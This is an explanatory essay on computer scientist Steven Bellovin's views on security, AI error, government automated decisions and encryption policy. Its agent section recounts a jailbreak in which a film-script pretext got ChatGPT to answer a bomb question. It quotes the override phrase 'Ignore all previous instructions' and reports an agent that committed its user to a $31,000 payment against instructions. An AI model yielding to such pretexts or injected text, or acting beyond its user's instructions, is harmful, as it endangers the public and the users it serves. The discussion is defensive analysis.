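# Steven Bellovin's security-engineering view of AI risk and policy

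## Bellovin's career and the security principles he reasons from

Steven M. Bellovin is an American computer scientist who has worked on network security since the 1980s and on the law and policy of computing since the 1990s. He helped create Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, co-wrote one of the first books on Internet security and served as chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. He has written one short chapter on today's artificial intelligence, in a free 2026 book for home computer users. He has written far more on encryption, privacy and automated decisions, and those papers bear on many of the same questions. In all of this work he reasons as a security engineer, asking how a system can fail and who might want it to.

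Bellovin came to security from system administration, as he told Farrow (2014) in *Interview with Steve Bellovin*. As a graduate student at the University of North Carolina in 1979, he helped write Netnews, the software behind Usenet, originally because administrators needed a convenient way to post announcements. In 1982 he joined Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, where staff used ordinary computers to route traffic between networks, and badly configured ones caused outages. A Sun workstation with no network address would assign itself one, sometimes accidentally taking the address of the router that connected a building to the rest of the Labs. Bellovin asked himself what would happen if someone did the same thing maliciously, and he says his career then "took a sharp turn" toward security.

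In 1994 Bellovin and William Cheswick, a Bell Labs colleague, published *Firewalls and Internet Security*, about the machines that filter traffic between an organisation's network and the outside world. Bellovin wrote the chapter on law by himself. He had begun to wonder about liability when company lawyers made the two men throw a hacker off a machine, and the interest lasted. According to his CV, he became a professor at Columbia University in 2005, was the FTC's chief technologist in 2012–13, and in 2016 was technology scholar at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes. Since 2025 he has been professor emeritus at Columbia and a senior affiliate scholar at Georgetown University's Institute for Technology Law & Policy.

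### Threat model and attack surface

In *Don't Get Hacked!* (2026), his book for home users, Bellovin explains a threat model, one of his basic terms, as a statement of what a defender wants to protect and against whom, including what the attacker is able to do. He gives two bicycle thefts as examples. In one, the owner had run a strong lock and cable through only the front wheel, which had a quick-release lever, so a thief with no tools detached the wheel and left with the rest of the bicycle. In the other, the thief wanted the whole bicycle, cut through a rather weak cable and rode away. The first owner lost most of the bicycle despite having a good lock and facing a thief with modest abilities, because the lock did not protect what the thief was after.

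A claim that a product is "secure" is incomplete without the "against whom" half of the definition, which identifies the attacker. Bellovin writes for people whose likely attackers are ordinary criminals after money or the use of a computer, and he tells readers who face an intelligence agency that they need different advice. Spies can also resort to what his mentor Bob Morris called "burglary, bribery, and blackmail," which better software does little to stop.

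An attack surface is the set of ways in which a system can be attacked. Bellovin illustrates this with a burglar trying to enter an apartment building. The burglar may find the front door open, follow a resident through it, or avoid the door attendant by entering through the garage. Ground-floor windows are another way in, which is why some city buildings have bars on them. A burglar with a ladder can also use the upper windows, as thieves did at the Louvre. In the 1960s, a gang stole the Star of India sapphire from the American Museum of Natural History in New York by climbing down a rope from a higher floor. The attack surface grows with the burglar's abilities even if the building stays the same, so a defender has to settle the threat model before assessing the attack surface.

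Risk also depends on how a program is used. A word processor full of security holes is a small risk to someone who opens only their own documents. For most people, an email program is the most dangerous software they own, because anyone can send it something. Bellovin applies the same test to security products. Antivirus software must monitor every route by which a malicious file might arrive, so it runs deep in the operating system with privileges that ordinary programs lack. An attacker who exploits a bug in it gains those privileges. Bellovin once recommended antivirus software, but he now thinks the case for it is unclear for a careful user with an up-to-date machine.

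### Why complexity makes systems insecure

Bellovin argues that complexity "has always been the enemy of security." A new feature requires new code, all code contains bugs, and more code contains more of them. Some fraction of those are security bugs, which let an attacker take control. If programmers make exploitable errors at a steady rate per line, a program ten times as long has ten times as many, and an attacker may need only one. Bellovin recalls that critics of a proposed anti-missile system noted that its communications software alone would run to a million or so lines. A web browser today has about thirty times that. Updates can also introduce bugs, since they are software too. Apple once shipped a patch that left iPhones unable to make calls.

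Bellovin knows that the error rate varies. He describes Google's mail software as some of the best anywhere, and he considers phones and tablets inherently safer than laptops, although they too run enormous programs, because their designers had learned more about writing secure code. So the principle is best read as a tendency. For a given level of skill and care, each added function reduces security somewhat, and a designer ought to have a reason for adding it.

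Dividing a large program into isolated parts helps less than one might hope. Bellovin told Farrow that engineers are good at building strong walls between components, but the components have to talk to each other through gates, and each gate needs a policy about what may pass. Specifying and implementing those policies is "what we're lousy at."

Bellovin applied several of these ideas in March 2025, after senior US officials accidentally included a journalist in a Signal group chat about war plans. Signal is a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipients' devices read a message. In *Security Turtles All the Way Down* (2025), he asks what "secure" means for such an app. He starts with the cryptography and judges Signal's protocol almost certainly correct. The National Security Agency (NSA) accepts AES-256, a standard modern cipher, for top secret material.

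That approval depends on the application being "properly implemented," and he is less confident about this. Signal has many features, and its developers release bug fixes often. He writes that he does not know whether the code is correct enough, but that he is nervous.

To identify users, the NSA's secure telephones apparently use certificates that carry each person's name and clearance level, and the screen shows the lower of the two parties' clearances. Signal reasonably omits such certificates, because it exists to let arbitrary people talk without a central authority, and only a central authority could issue them. The phone itself is another weakness. People discussing war plans have foreign intelligence agencies as adversaries, and an ordinary phone will almost certainly not withstand them. An agency that has broken into the phone can read messages on the screen without breaking the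 encryption. The government therefore requires top secret conversations to take place in specially protected rooms where personal phones are forbidden. The officials bypassed this procedural safeguard along with the others when they chose Signal, and one member of the chat was in Russia at the time.

Bellovin calls the journalist's presence in the Signal chat the least of the problems. Someone may have tapped the wrong name on a list, and a system built for secrets probably would not have listed that name. The episode is not evidence against Signal as a tool for its intended users, because the officials had a different threat model from the app's designers.

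The post plainly blames the users in the Signal case, which is in slight tension with the book, where Bellovin tells readers that being hacked is not their fault and that any compromise blamed on a user's mistake is really a sign of a weakness in the system. The two positions are compatible if he is distinguishing mistakes made within a system, which good design should make harmless, from decisions to bypass a safer system that people had access to. He does not make this distinction himself, and real cases will often involve both, since people tend to bypass systems that are slow or irritating to use.

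A year later, Bellovin gave the most general form of his view in *In Memoriam: Peter G. Neumann* (2026), a memorial to a computer scientist known for cataloguing computer failures, who had died that May. As his example, he asks who is to blame for a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess data overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses that data carefully can take over the program.

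Bellovin considers who might be to blame when a program runs past the end of an array. It may be the programmer. He knew a very good one who, some forty years ago, wrote a whole library of text-handling routines before starting on a sensitive program, because he did not trust himself to get it right otherwise. The fault may instead lie with C, the language in which people wrote much of this software. But the C standard leaves the result of such an overrun undefined, so a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is free to add a check. The check would change how programs represent memory addresses, breaking compatibility with existing software and with the operating system. It would also slow programs down, so one might blame compilers that optimise poorly, or hardware that does not make the check fast, since the Burroughs B5000 checked array bounds in hardware in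 1962.

Bellovin faults the system as a whole, because all these pieces interact. A possible objection is that this leaves nobody in particular responsible for acting. The B5000 gives the objection some support, since a change at one layer could have stopped the bug decades ago. But the example also explains why so few people made that change, which would have reduced speed and compatibility at other layers. Bellovin's point is about where to look for remedies, and some layers may still be much better places to intervene than others.

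### Learning from failures as aviation does

When a failure has several interacting causes, someone has to investigate to find them. Bellovin has argued since at least 2012 that computing needs a counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates air crashes. In the slides for a talk, *A Cyber NTSB*, he works through a 2008 plane crash. A relay failed and disabled a heater. A mechanic cleared the plane to fly in that day's weather without diagnosing the fault. An extra person was in the cockpit, the copilot took a phone call, and the crew did not use the takeoff checklist. They failed to set the slats, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. A warning system should have alerted them, but it depended on the same relay. Without an investigation, the public would have known only that a plane had crashed on takeoff.

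He also examines the 2017 theft of personal data on about 150 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. A patch for Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, came out on 7 March, and attackers were exploiting the hole widely by 9 March. Equifax told its staff that day to install the patch within 48 hours, but someone failed to do so. A scan on 15 March missed the vulnerable machines. The intruders began taking sensitive data on 13 May, and nobody noticed until 30 July. The failure to install the patch explains very little on its own, and Bellovin asks why at each step. He asks why the security staff needed a scan to learn which web servers the company had, and why a company so dependent on computing used a tool that required programmers to rebuild each application to apply a fix.

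Investigations of disasters also leave out the defences that worked. Aviation learns about those from near misses. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes the fatal crash into a mountain that led to aviation's reporting system. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic instruction and barely cleared the same mountain, but that airline warned only its own pilots. Pilots, controllers and ground crew can now report such events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which a contractor runs for NASA so that reports do not go to the regulator. Specialists may call the reporter for details, and they remove all names before publication. The regulator offers reporters immunity from penalties under certain conditions, which include filing within ten days and having no violation in the previous five years (NASA, 2021).

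In *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"*, Bair, Bellovin and colleagues (2018) proposed the Cyber Safety Reporting System, a computing version of aviation's near-miss reporting. In a 2017 draft, they wrote that compulsory reporting would yield better data and make firms bear more of the cost of their own insecurity, but would be difficult to set up. They proposed a voluntary scheme as the alternative. In *Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2017), Bellovin explains why near misses suit such a scheme. Many planes land at O'Hare each day, so a report about one of them can stay anonymous, whereas a report of a breach affecting 145 million people immediately identifies the company. A company that fended off an attack also reveals less by describing it and has no victims to sue it. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), a workshop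 report on which Bellovin was an adviser, also found near misses easier to investigate.

In the talk, he lists several weak points in the analogy. Two data centres are much less alike than two aircraft of the same model, so lessons transfer less easily between them. Many intrusions stay invisible unless the victim reports them. A near miss is also hard to define on a network that outsiders probe all day. Shostack and Bellovin (2018) asked a federal agency to bring industry and regulators together on the plan, and the first task they listed was "Defining accident and near miss".

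In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of an investigating body, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its first members took their seats in February 2022. In *Thoughts on the Executive Order*, Shostack quotes the verdict he and Bellovin published at the time, which called the board a good first step and possibly all that was feasible without legislation. They wanted a board with its own expert staff and independence from any regulator, because the regulations might themselves be at fault.

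The board's record was mixed. It completed three reviews, covering a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a Chinese-linked intrusion into Microsoft's email service. *On the Cyber Safety Review Board*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, faults the board for never investigating SolarWinds, the Russian operation that had prompted its creation, and for simplistic advice such as telling companies to patch faster. The Microsoft review had more effect. A Lawfare article credits it with moving the company to "dramatic, public action," but asks for clearer rules on which cases the board takes.

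In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee, including the CSRB. In a memo reported in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, the acting secretary wrote of "eliminating the misuse of resources." Bellovin called the move dangerous and "based solely on politics," and predicted that future committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. He argued partly from his experience serving on one DHS committee and advising another under Presidents Bush and Obama. He recalled members with very different outlooks dropping a popular proposal once a colleague confirmed that it was unconstitutional. His experience is good evidence of how the committees used to work, but weaker evidence of why the administration dismissed their members. His objection to the timing doesn't depend on the administration's motive. The board was in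 the middle of investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had hacked nine US telecommunications firms.

That review never resumed. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reported that the board still had no members in late November 2026. Within six days that month, Microsoft's email failed worldwide, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the country, and an internal NSA network went down. Officials tied none of these failures to hackers. Microsoft's preliminary account resembles one of Bellovin's examples. According to that account, a surge of traffic hit a defect introduced by a July fix while nearly 14 percent of capacity was offline for an unrelated reason. Load testing had missed the defect partly because it concentrated on weaker hardware. But Microsoft wrote the account, and no federal agency has published a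 study of the failures together. A fully staffed board might not have done so either, because it had no power to compel evidence, could not choose its own cases, and had never reviewed an accidental outage.

Bellovin's post does not address some objections in Congress to the old board. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained in 2025 that nothing prevented conflicts of interest among its members. The permanent expert staff that Bellovin and Shostack had asked for would partly address that complaint. Two bills now propose a successor. The bipartisan bill, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. That agency is part of DHS, so the bill would repeat the arrangement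 Bellovin objects to. Senator Ed Markey's September bill is closer to Bellovin's model because it would create an independent board with subpoena power. Both bills are in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

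## Errors in language models, AI agents and government decision systems

The software in Bellovin's older examples failed because someone had written, configured or patched it badly. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can give a wrong answer even when it is working as designed. Bellovin explains why in his fullest direct account of AI, the chapter on it in his 2026 book for home users. He warns at the start that the chapter may soon be obsolete, and that it is too early to tell whether AI will become safer and more accurate or more dangerous.

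### How a language model produces a wrong answer

Developers train an LLM on a vast amount of text, from which it builds a statistical model of what is likely to come next. In Bellovin's example, something like "Bye!" follows the phrase "See you later" perhaps 95 percent of the time. Occasionally the next word is "alligator," which generally leads to "After while, crocodile," a reply that would never appear otherwise. An LLM makes such predictions on a vastly larger scale, with far more complex patterns. Bellovin borrows the name "spicy autocomplete" for LLMs, after the phone feature that suggests the next few words of a message.

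A program that works this way produces text that resembles a correct answer but may not be correct. When ChatGPT first became popular, Bellovin asked it questions about himself whose answers were easy to find online. Its answers sounded right, but it consistently got things wrong, including his college, major, graduation year and books. He also mentions lawyers who filed court papers with invented cases, and a police department that tried using AI to write reports from bodycam footage. *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background of one video, and the report had an officer turning into a frog.

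Bellovin's rule is never to rely on such a system unless you check the output very carefully or don't care whether it is right. He follows it himself. For example, he used a generative photo editor to remove some signs from a picture of a gate, where he could see at once whether the result was good enough.

ChatGPT now gives a correct biography of Bellovin, with links to its sources. The improvement shows that the autocomplete account, which describes how a model generates text, is a poor guide to how often the text is right. Developers now also reward models during training for correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and they connect models to search engines.

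Bellovin doubts that generative AI will lead to artificial general intelligence, which he describes roughly as a system with at least human intelligence that can learn new tasks as easily as a person does. He attributes the doubt partly to "a lot of experts," but doesn't name them or give their argument. His own argument concerns the Turing test, which counts a computer as intelligent if its side of a written conversation passes for a human's. Programs like ChatGPT appear to pass, but conversation is only one ability, and Bellovin holds that general intelligence also requires taking on unfamiliar tasks. Fluent conversation is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. This does not rule out that generative AI could achieve it, and Bellovin has no doubt that the systems will improve.

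Bellovin's rule about checking applies however advanced the technology becomes. A model that is usually right can still be wrong on a particular question, and one correct answer is limited evidence that the next will be correct.

### Agents that act on their own output

An AI agent is a language model with tools and permissions that let it act, for example by sending email or booking a flight. Bellovin considers agents the main risk to ordinary users apart from the loss of privacy. He cites a New York Times report of an agent that arranged a meeting for its user but, despite its instructions, committed him to paying $31,000 he could not afford.

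Part of the difficulty is randomness. If a model gives one answer a probability of 75 percent and another 25 percent, it will choose the second about a quarter of the time. In more than 60 years of programming, Bellovin has seen only a handful of exceptions to the rule that a computer does what its program tells it to do. LLMs depart from that rule by design. Asked to book a flight from New York to San Jose, a human travel agent would ask whether the customer meant California or Costa Rica. An AI agent might ask too, but it might also choose California because the user usually flies there, or Costa Rica by chance. Operators can remove much of the randomness by making the model always choose the likeliest word, but the model can still make mistakes and will tend to repeat them.

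Attackers can also trick an agent. Bellovin once asked ChatGPT how to make a bomb, and it refused. He then said he was writing a film script and wanted the villain's method to be realistic, and ChatGPT answered. He traces this weakness to inband control, in which commands travel over the same channel as ordinary content. The telephone network worked this way until the 1970s, and hobbyists could make free calls by playing its control tones into the line. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the controls to a separate data network that callers could not reach.

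Developers of LLMs do not seem to have that option. A model consists of perhaps a trillion numbers that make no sense to a human reader, so developers mostly control it with written instructions, placed before the user's text and written in the same kind of language. They have blocked simple tricks such as "Ignore all previous instructions," but people keep finding new ones. Bellovin thinks that probably no defence will ever stop a sufficiently clever user. An agent that reads email or web pages has a larger attack surface, because strangers' text enters through the same channel. However, developers can also put limits outside the model. For instance, if they give an agent no access to a bank account, clever wording will not give it access.

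Agents can cause harm without an attacker, as the one that committed its user to paying $31,000 did. Bellovin writes that the advice to check output "goes double" for agents, but a check is useful only if it comes before the agent acts. The user would have to approve important steps in advance or restrict what the agent can do.

In the chapter, Bellovin takes no position on human extinction or on how to align AI systems with human values. The wider risks he lists are rising electricity prices, water shortages near data centres, the loss of entry-level jobs and more expensive memory chips. His blog does not cover these questions in more depth when it discusses AI. *New Report*, a post announcing a 2024 study of government AI that he co-wrote, consists almost entirely of the study's abstract.

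### Why an explanation is not enough

Someone whose disability benefits depend on an agency's software cannot decline to rely on it, as a home user of an AI system can. In January 2024 Bellovin held a workshop on this problem with Susan Landau, a security researcher at Tufts University, James Dempsey, a law lecturer at Berkeley, and Ece Kamar of Microsoft. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) defines contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. All four organisers signed its 17 recommendations. In June *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) added a summary of the discussion, which Landau and Dempsey wrote with the science writer Robert Pool.

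The right to contest a government decision is older than AI. Bellovin's lecture slides, *Contestability*, start with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York City had stopped a man's welfare payments without a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that recipients must have a chance to be heard that suits their "capacities and circumstances." In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), people won on due process grounds after Michigan denied them assistance because an ordinary database wrongly listed them as wanted for felonies. Bellovin concludes that no form of automation takes away existing rights.

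A decision can go wrong because developers trained the system on inaccurate, biased or irrelevant data, a problem Bellovin explained to general readers in a 2019 Ars Technica article on biased algorithms. The software may also misrepresent the law that governs the programme. The agency may have wrong facts about the person, or an official may misread the system's recommendation. Some tools are probabilistic and will produce some errors even if no one makes a mistake.

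An explanation of a decision helps most when the system has the facts wrong, and less when it measures the wrong thing. A claimant who learns that the system recorded her age as 65 can prove that she is 66. Landau and colleagues describe a health programme that used patients' past costs to decide who needed extra care. Past spending understated the needs of Black patients, and a tool based on actual needs would have recommended about twice as many of them for extra care. An explanation that cited a patient's low past costs would have been accurate even though the decision was bad.

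Explanations of a complex model's results may be inaccurate, because developers often use a second, simpler method to estimate which factors mattered. Researchers have shown that a model can rely on race while the explanation points to innocuous factors. Another technique is to tell applicants what would have changed the outcome, such as a higher income. But unless developers constrain the model, it may approve a loan at an income of $50,000, refuse it at $50,500 and approve it again at $51,000.

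Designers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model that people can read. Researchers built one such model of stroke risk from the records of 12,586 patients and 4,418 medical factors. It consists of six if-then rules and a default. The first rule assigns a risk of 58.9 percent to patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, and the default assigns 8.7 percent to patients who match none of the rules. The model was more accurate than the other machine-learning systems developed for the task. The four organisers acknowledge in the report that popular techniques are often more accurate but harder to understand. They still recommend that designers choose an understandable technique wherever a decision can harm someone, and avoid techniques that make it impossible to contest a decision.

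### Human review and the Idaho case

Agencies often answer such concerns by saying that a person makes the final decision. In a later article also titled *Challenging the Machine*, Landau and Dempsey (2024) give the example of a loan officer whose rules allow loans only to people with credit scores above 580. When the officer rejects an applicant with a score of exactly 580, the algorithm has in effect made the decision. The recommendations therefore also cover software that only supports a human decision.

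Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud offers some evidence on how much human involvement reduces errors. Between October 2013 and September 2015, it decided 40,195 fraud cases on its own, and a later review found that 85 percent of those findings were wrong. In another 22,589 cases with some human involvement, the error rate was 44 percent, which is still far too high for accusations of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not precisely measure the effect of human review.

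The report's fullest example concerns Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. In 2011 Idaho introduced a new way to set budgets for disabled people who need help at home with activities such as eating and dressing. An assessor scored each person's needs on a form and typed the results into a digital tool, which calculated a budget. Idaho claimed that the formulas were a trade secret. People soon called the state's legal aid office to say that Idaho had slashed their benefits and that they did not know why.

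Their lawyers sued in 2012, and the case grew into a class action for thousands of people. They had to establish that an automated system existed, then fight for the formula and the data behind it. They spent tens of thousands of dollars on experts to find flaws in the formula. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the system violated due process, that recipients and their advocates must have access to proprietary information about the assessment, and that Idaho must ensure everyone had a suitable representative to help with a challenge. The state agreed to build a new system in consultation with recipients, but in 2023 it was still trying to keep them from seeing the new system's user manual. It lost again in March 2024. The technology was not advanced, and an explanation alone would not have given the claimants lawyers, experts or a way to change the formula.

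Lawyers at the workshop described another obstacle in benefits hearings, which the report calls "criteria displacement." The legal test for care may be medical necessity, but a judge may ask only whether the assessor entered the answers correctly. In one assessment with 286 questions, only 60 affected the result, so a claimant had to find an error and show that it was in one of those 60. The report says that fewer than 5 percent of such appeals succeed, but gives no source.

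### What agencies should design and buy

Landau and colleagues want agencies to consider contestability before they decide whether to automate. An agency should tell the public when it is planning an automated system, and tell individuals when automation was used in their case and what they must show to challenge the result. The people affected should take part in the design, and the agency should test the appeal process on real cases before launch. Claimants must be able to present any legally relevant evidence, even if the software ignores it. The agency also needs a way to abandon a system that isn't contestable enough, and a high rate of challenges is one warning sign.

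When someone challenges a decision, the same inputs must also produce the same output. An ordinary chatbot would not meet this requirement because of the randomness Bellovin describes in his book. An agency that used an LLM would have to control the random choices and keep the exact version of the model and everything it had read.

Contractors build many of these systems, so the authors want contracts to require contestability as a core feature. Buying decision software is more like training police officers than buying police cars, because the design contains policy choices that the agency should not leave to the vendor. Agencies therefore need enough expertise to question a vendor's training data and model. The authors recommend a central federal training institute and suggest that agencies start with low-risk systems, whose failures would not harm anyone.

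### What reached federal guidance

On 28 March 2024, four weeks after the recommendations appeared, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued a memo on their use of AI. Agencies had to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. Where practicable, they also had to offer human review and let people opt out in favour of a human alternative. Landau and Dempsey were pleased to find several of the workshop's recommendations in the memo, but added that they were "probably not the only source."

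That caution is justified. According to Tufts University's *Contestability in government-related AI systems*, the same recommendations had appeared in other reports, and OMB had published a draft of the memo in 2023. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace the memo to a decade of advocacy and to the Biden administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Friedler helped write the blueprint and contributed to the memo. The memo also omitted the workshop's central demand, that contestability be a design requirement. It did not ensure that people challenging a decision could see the documents vendors gave to agencies.

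The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) still requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train their operators. Agencies must also offer human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate." A system can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, which matches the workshop's view of decision-support software. Agencies must stop using systems that do not comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

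Friedler and Selbst emphasise how much of the structure survived, but note that the new memo gives less priority to bias and equity. The changes weaken contestability more than this suggests. The new list of minimum practices no longer includes individual notice of an adverse AI decision or the general right to opt out. An appeal is of little use to someone who does not know that software contributed to the decision, so the workshop's organisers made notice their first recommendation. The memo's definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it would probably not cover a database match like Michigan's. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant in court still has to rely on the Constitution and the laws governing each programme.

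### Trade secrets, cost and delay

Vendors want to keep their methods from competitors, and may charge more or decline to bid if they must disclose them. Landau and colleagues reply that agencies should settle disclosure in the contract, by owning the rights to the technology or obtaining a licence to reveal relevant details. They accept that a system's logic may prove useless to someone challenging a decision, but object to settling that question in advance on the basis of a secrecy claim.

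Bellovin had taken a similar position on criminal trials in *Seeking the Source* (2020), written with Landau and two others. They argued that defendants have a constitutional right to examine the source code of software that produces evidence against them. But in later slides, he writes that access to the code in an AI case "is not sufficient, though it may be necessary." Someone challenging the system would also need the training data, which may contain other people's private information. Even the system's developers may struggle to understand its output.

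Objections about cost and delay are harder to answer. Stanford RegLab (2024), a research group that works on government use of AI, urged "agility, not red tape" in a letter about the federal guidance. It warned that adding to years-long delays would deny the public both the benefits of AI and protection from its risks. Slow decisions also harm claimants. The average wait for an initial decision on a Social Security disability claim rose from 120 to 218 days between fiscal years 2019 and 2023. But the agency had been a pioneer in using AI for such claims, so automation had not prevented the backlog.

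The authors acknowledge that designing for contestability slows development and use. They limit the burden by applying their recommendations only to systems that affect individuals, and by letting the level of contestability vary with the setting. This partly meets RegLab's request that the government distinguish between types of AI and types of benefit. Courts applying due process law also weigh the government's administrative burden against the person's interest and the risk of error.

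In *Challenging the Machine*, their March 2024 Lawfare summary of the recommendations, Landau and Dempsey add that individual challenges can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run, but they don't estimate the savings. Michigan's experience with MiDAS lends the claim some support, because reviewers later overturned about 70 percent of nearly 63,000 fraud findings, and earlier challenges might have exposed the fault before it affected so many people. But MiDAS was an extreme failure, and making a fairly accurate system contestable would save much less.

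## Government access to encrypted messages and scanning on phones

Governments have asked companies to change working encryption software so that police can read the data it protects. Bellovin has opposed such demands since the 1990s, usually alongside other specialists and mainly on engineering grounds.

Officials want exceptional access, a built-in way for a government to read encrypted data, usually under legal authority. In about 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a backdoor for its own use. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who often writes with Bellovin, found a way to make the chip encrypt without the backdoor. Bellovin recalls in *Computer Science and the Law* (2025), a magazine column, that at least two other backdoor schemes had flaws that let attackers read other people's data. The government had given up on the idea by 2000. In 1992 the FBI had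 warned that within three years it would be able to understand at most 40 percent of its wiretaps, but police surveillance improved instead.

### Why built-in access weakens encryption

By 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, were again asking for access to encrypted messages. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued against it in *Keys under doormats*. Bellovin was one of the fifteen authors, most of whom had written a similar report in 1997. They asked whether anyone could build the access without endangering everybody else, though they did not dispute that police should be able to carry out lawful surveillance orders.

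Many programs encrypt a message with a temporary key, then encrypt that key so that only the recipient can recover it. To give police access, the program could encrypt a second copy of the temporary key for an escrow agent, a third party that would use it when the law required. But this would undo forward secrecy, a practice in which devices agree on a new key for each exchange and delete it right after, so that someone who later breaks in cannot read old messages. With escrow, a thief who stole the agent's master key could open every message that ever relied on it. Abelson and colleagues found this problem in all known methods of escrow. Modern programs also use the temporary key to prove that nobody has altered a message, so anyone who obtained the key could forge messages as well as read them.

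Escrow would also add complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to build and test the new features. Police would use them in secret, which would make testing harder.

Whoever stored the keys would also become a target for criminals and spies. Security engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but police want access too quickly for either precaution. It is also unclear which governments would get access. Bellovin and his co-authors asked whether a British developer with users in China would have to give the Chinese police access, and whether German firms would use a system that the US government could open.

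Some of these objections are weaker for stored data. Forward secrecy protects messages in transit, whereas a phone or backup must keep its key for as long as the owner wants the data. The main objections to access to stored data are therefore complexity and the danger of storing keys for the police. The paper did not prove that safe access is impossible. Officials had published no detailed requirements, and the authors argued that legislators should reject the demand unless someone produced a concrete proposal.

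Telephone networks provide some evidence of the security risks, because governments have long required wiretap access to them. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown eavesdroppers used the lawful-access interface in one of Vodafone Greece's telephone switches to listen to about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister. The NSA found security problems in every switch submitted for testing under wiretap rules.

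The Salt Typhoon attacks on US telephone companies are a more recent case. Landau, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) write in *The U.K.'s Plan for Electronic Eavesdropping Poses Cybersecurity Risks* that the investigation led to the discovery of Chinese intrusions into networks in at least 80 countries. In *The Dangers Lurking in the U.K.'s Plan for Electronic Eavesdropping*, Muffett quotes Landau's explanation that the hackers entered through flaws in telephone signalling systems. Centralised wiretapping, a result of a US law requiring access, then made it easier for them to learn whom the government was watching. The wiretap system was therefore the means of eavesdropping in Athens, but only made the damage worse in the United States. Although neither case involved a store of decryption keys, both support the prediction that outsiders will exploit access built for the police.

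### Hacking suspects instead

As an alternative, Bellovin, Blaze, Landau and Sandy Clark suggested in papers from 2013 and 2014 that police with a court's authorisation should break into a suspect's device through existing flaws in its software. This would add no new weakness to anyone else's device. The FBI was already doing it on a small scale.

The proposal has drawbacks, most of which the four authors raised themselves. Police who rely on a flaw have a reason to leave it unrepaired, which exposes everyone else who uses the same software. If they buy flaws, they join a market in which many of the sellers and other buyers are criminals. Local forces may lack the skill to use the tools, criminals may capture and reuse them, and a hack may fail. The authors judged these problems preferable, on balance, to making online systems more complex and less secure, but they didn't base that comparison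 on measurements. Hacking also can't guarantee access in every case, which is what Comey and Cameron wanted.

French and Dutch police later showed that hacking can work on a large scale. They took over the update server for Encrochat, a chat app used by drug dealers, and sent out an altered version that made messages easy to intercept. But this was much broader than breaking into one suspect's phone.

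### How a phone would scan a photo

Since 2018, intelligence and police agencies have lobbied for client-side scanning, in which software on a user's device checks content for prohibited material and can report matches. The software checks content before encryption or after decryption, so nobody needs to break the encryption or hold a spare key. Bellovin and thirteen co-authors examined the idea in detail in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), and a journal published a version in 2024.

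Apple had announced the first concrete design in August 2021, to look for known images of child sexual abuse. Under Apple's plan, an iPhone would scan a photo only if its owner had turned on synchronisation with iCloud, Apple's online storage. The check would work as follows:

1. The phone computes a perceptual hash of the photo, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the image slightly or saves it in another format.
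2. The phone compares the fingerprint with a list that Apple has sent to every device. A fingerprint goes on the list only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions have supplied it.
3. Cryptography hides the result from the phone, and Apple's servers can detect matches only after about thirty photos on the device have matched.
4. The servers then reveal low-resolution copies and check them with a second, secret hash function. An Apple employee looks at what remains and decides whether to make a report.

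A perceptual hash can find only close copies of images already on the list. The alternative is a machine-learning classifier, which developers train on examples of both prohibited and innocent material. A classifier can recognise new images of the same kind and is usually the best tool for video and text. Later steps, such as human review, can be the same with either method.

### False alarms and evasion

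Both methods sometimes flag innocent content. Suppose people send a billion images a day through a service, and its scanner wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. It will produce a million false alarms a day. If one image in 100,000 is illegal and the scanner finds all of those, it will also produce 10,000 correct alarms, so about 99 percent of the alarms will be false.

These figures are invented, and a good perceptual hash should produce far fewer false matches. Apple's threshold of thirty matches would also help. At the 0.1 percent rate, someone with 1,000 photos would have one false match on average. But someone with 30,000 photos would have about thirty, so a threshold cannot make up for a scanner that is often wrong. Classifiers are the greater worry, especially for text, because a criminal, a novelist and a hunter may all write the same words.

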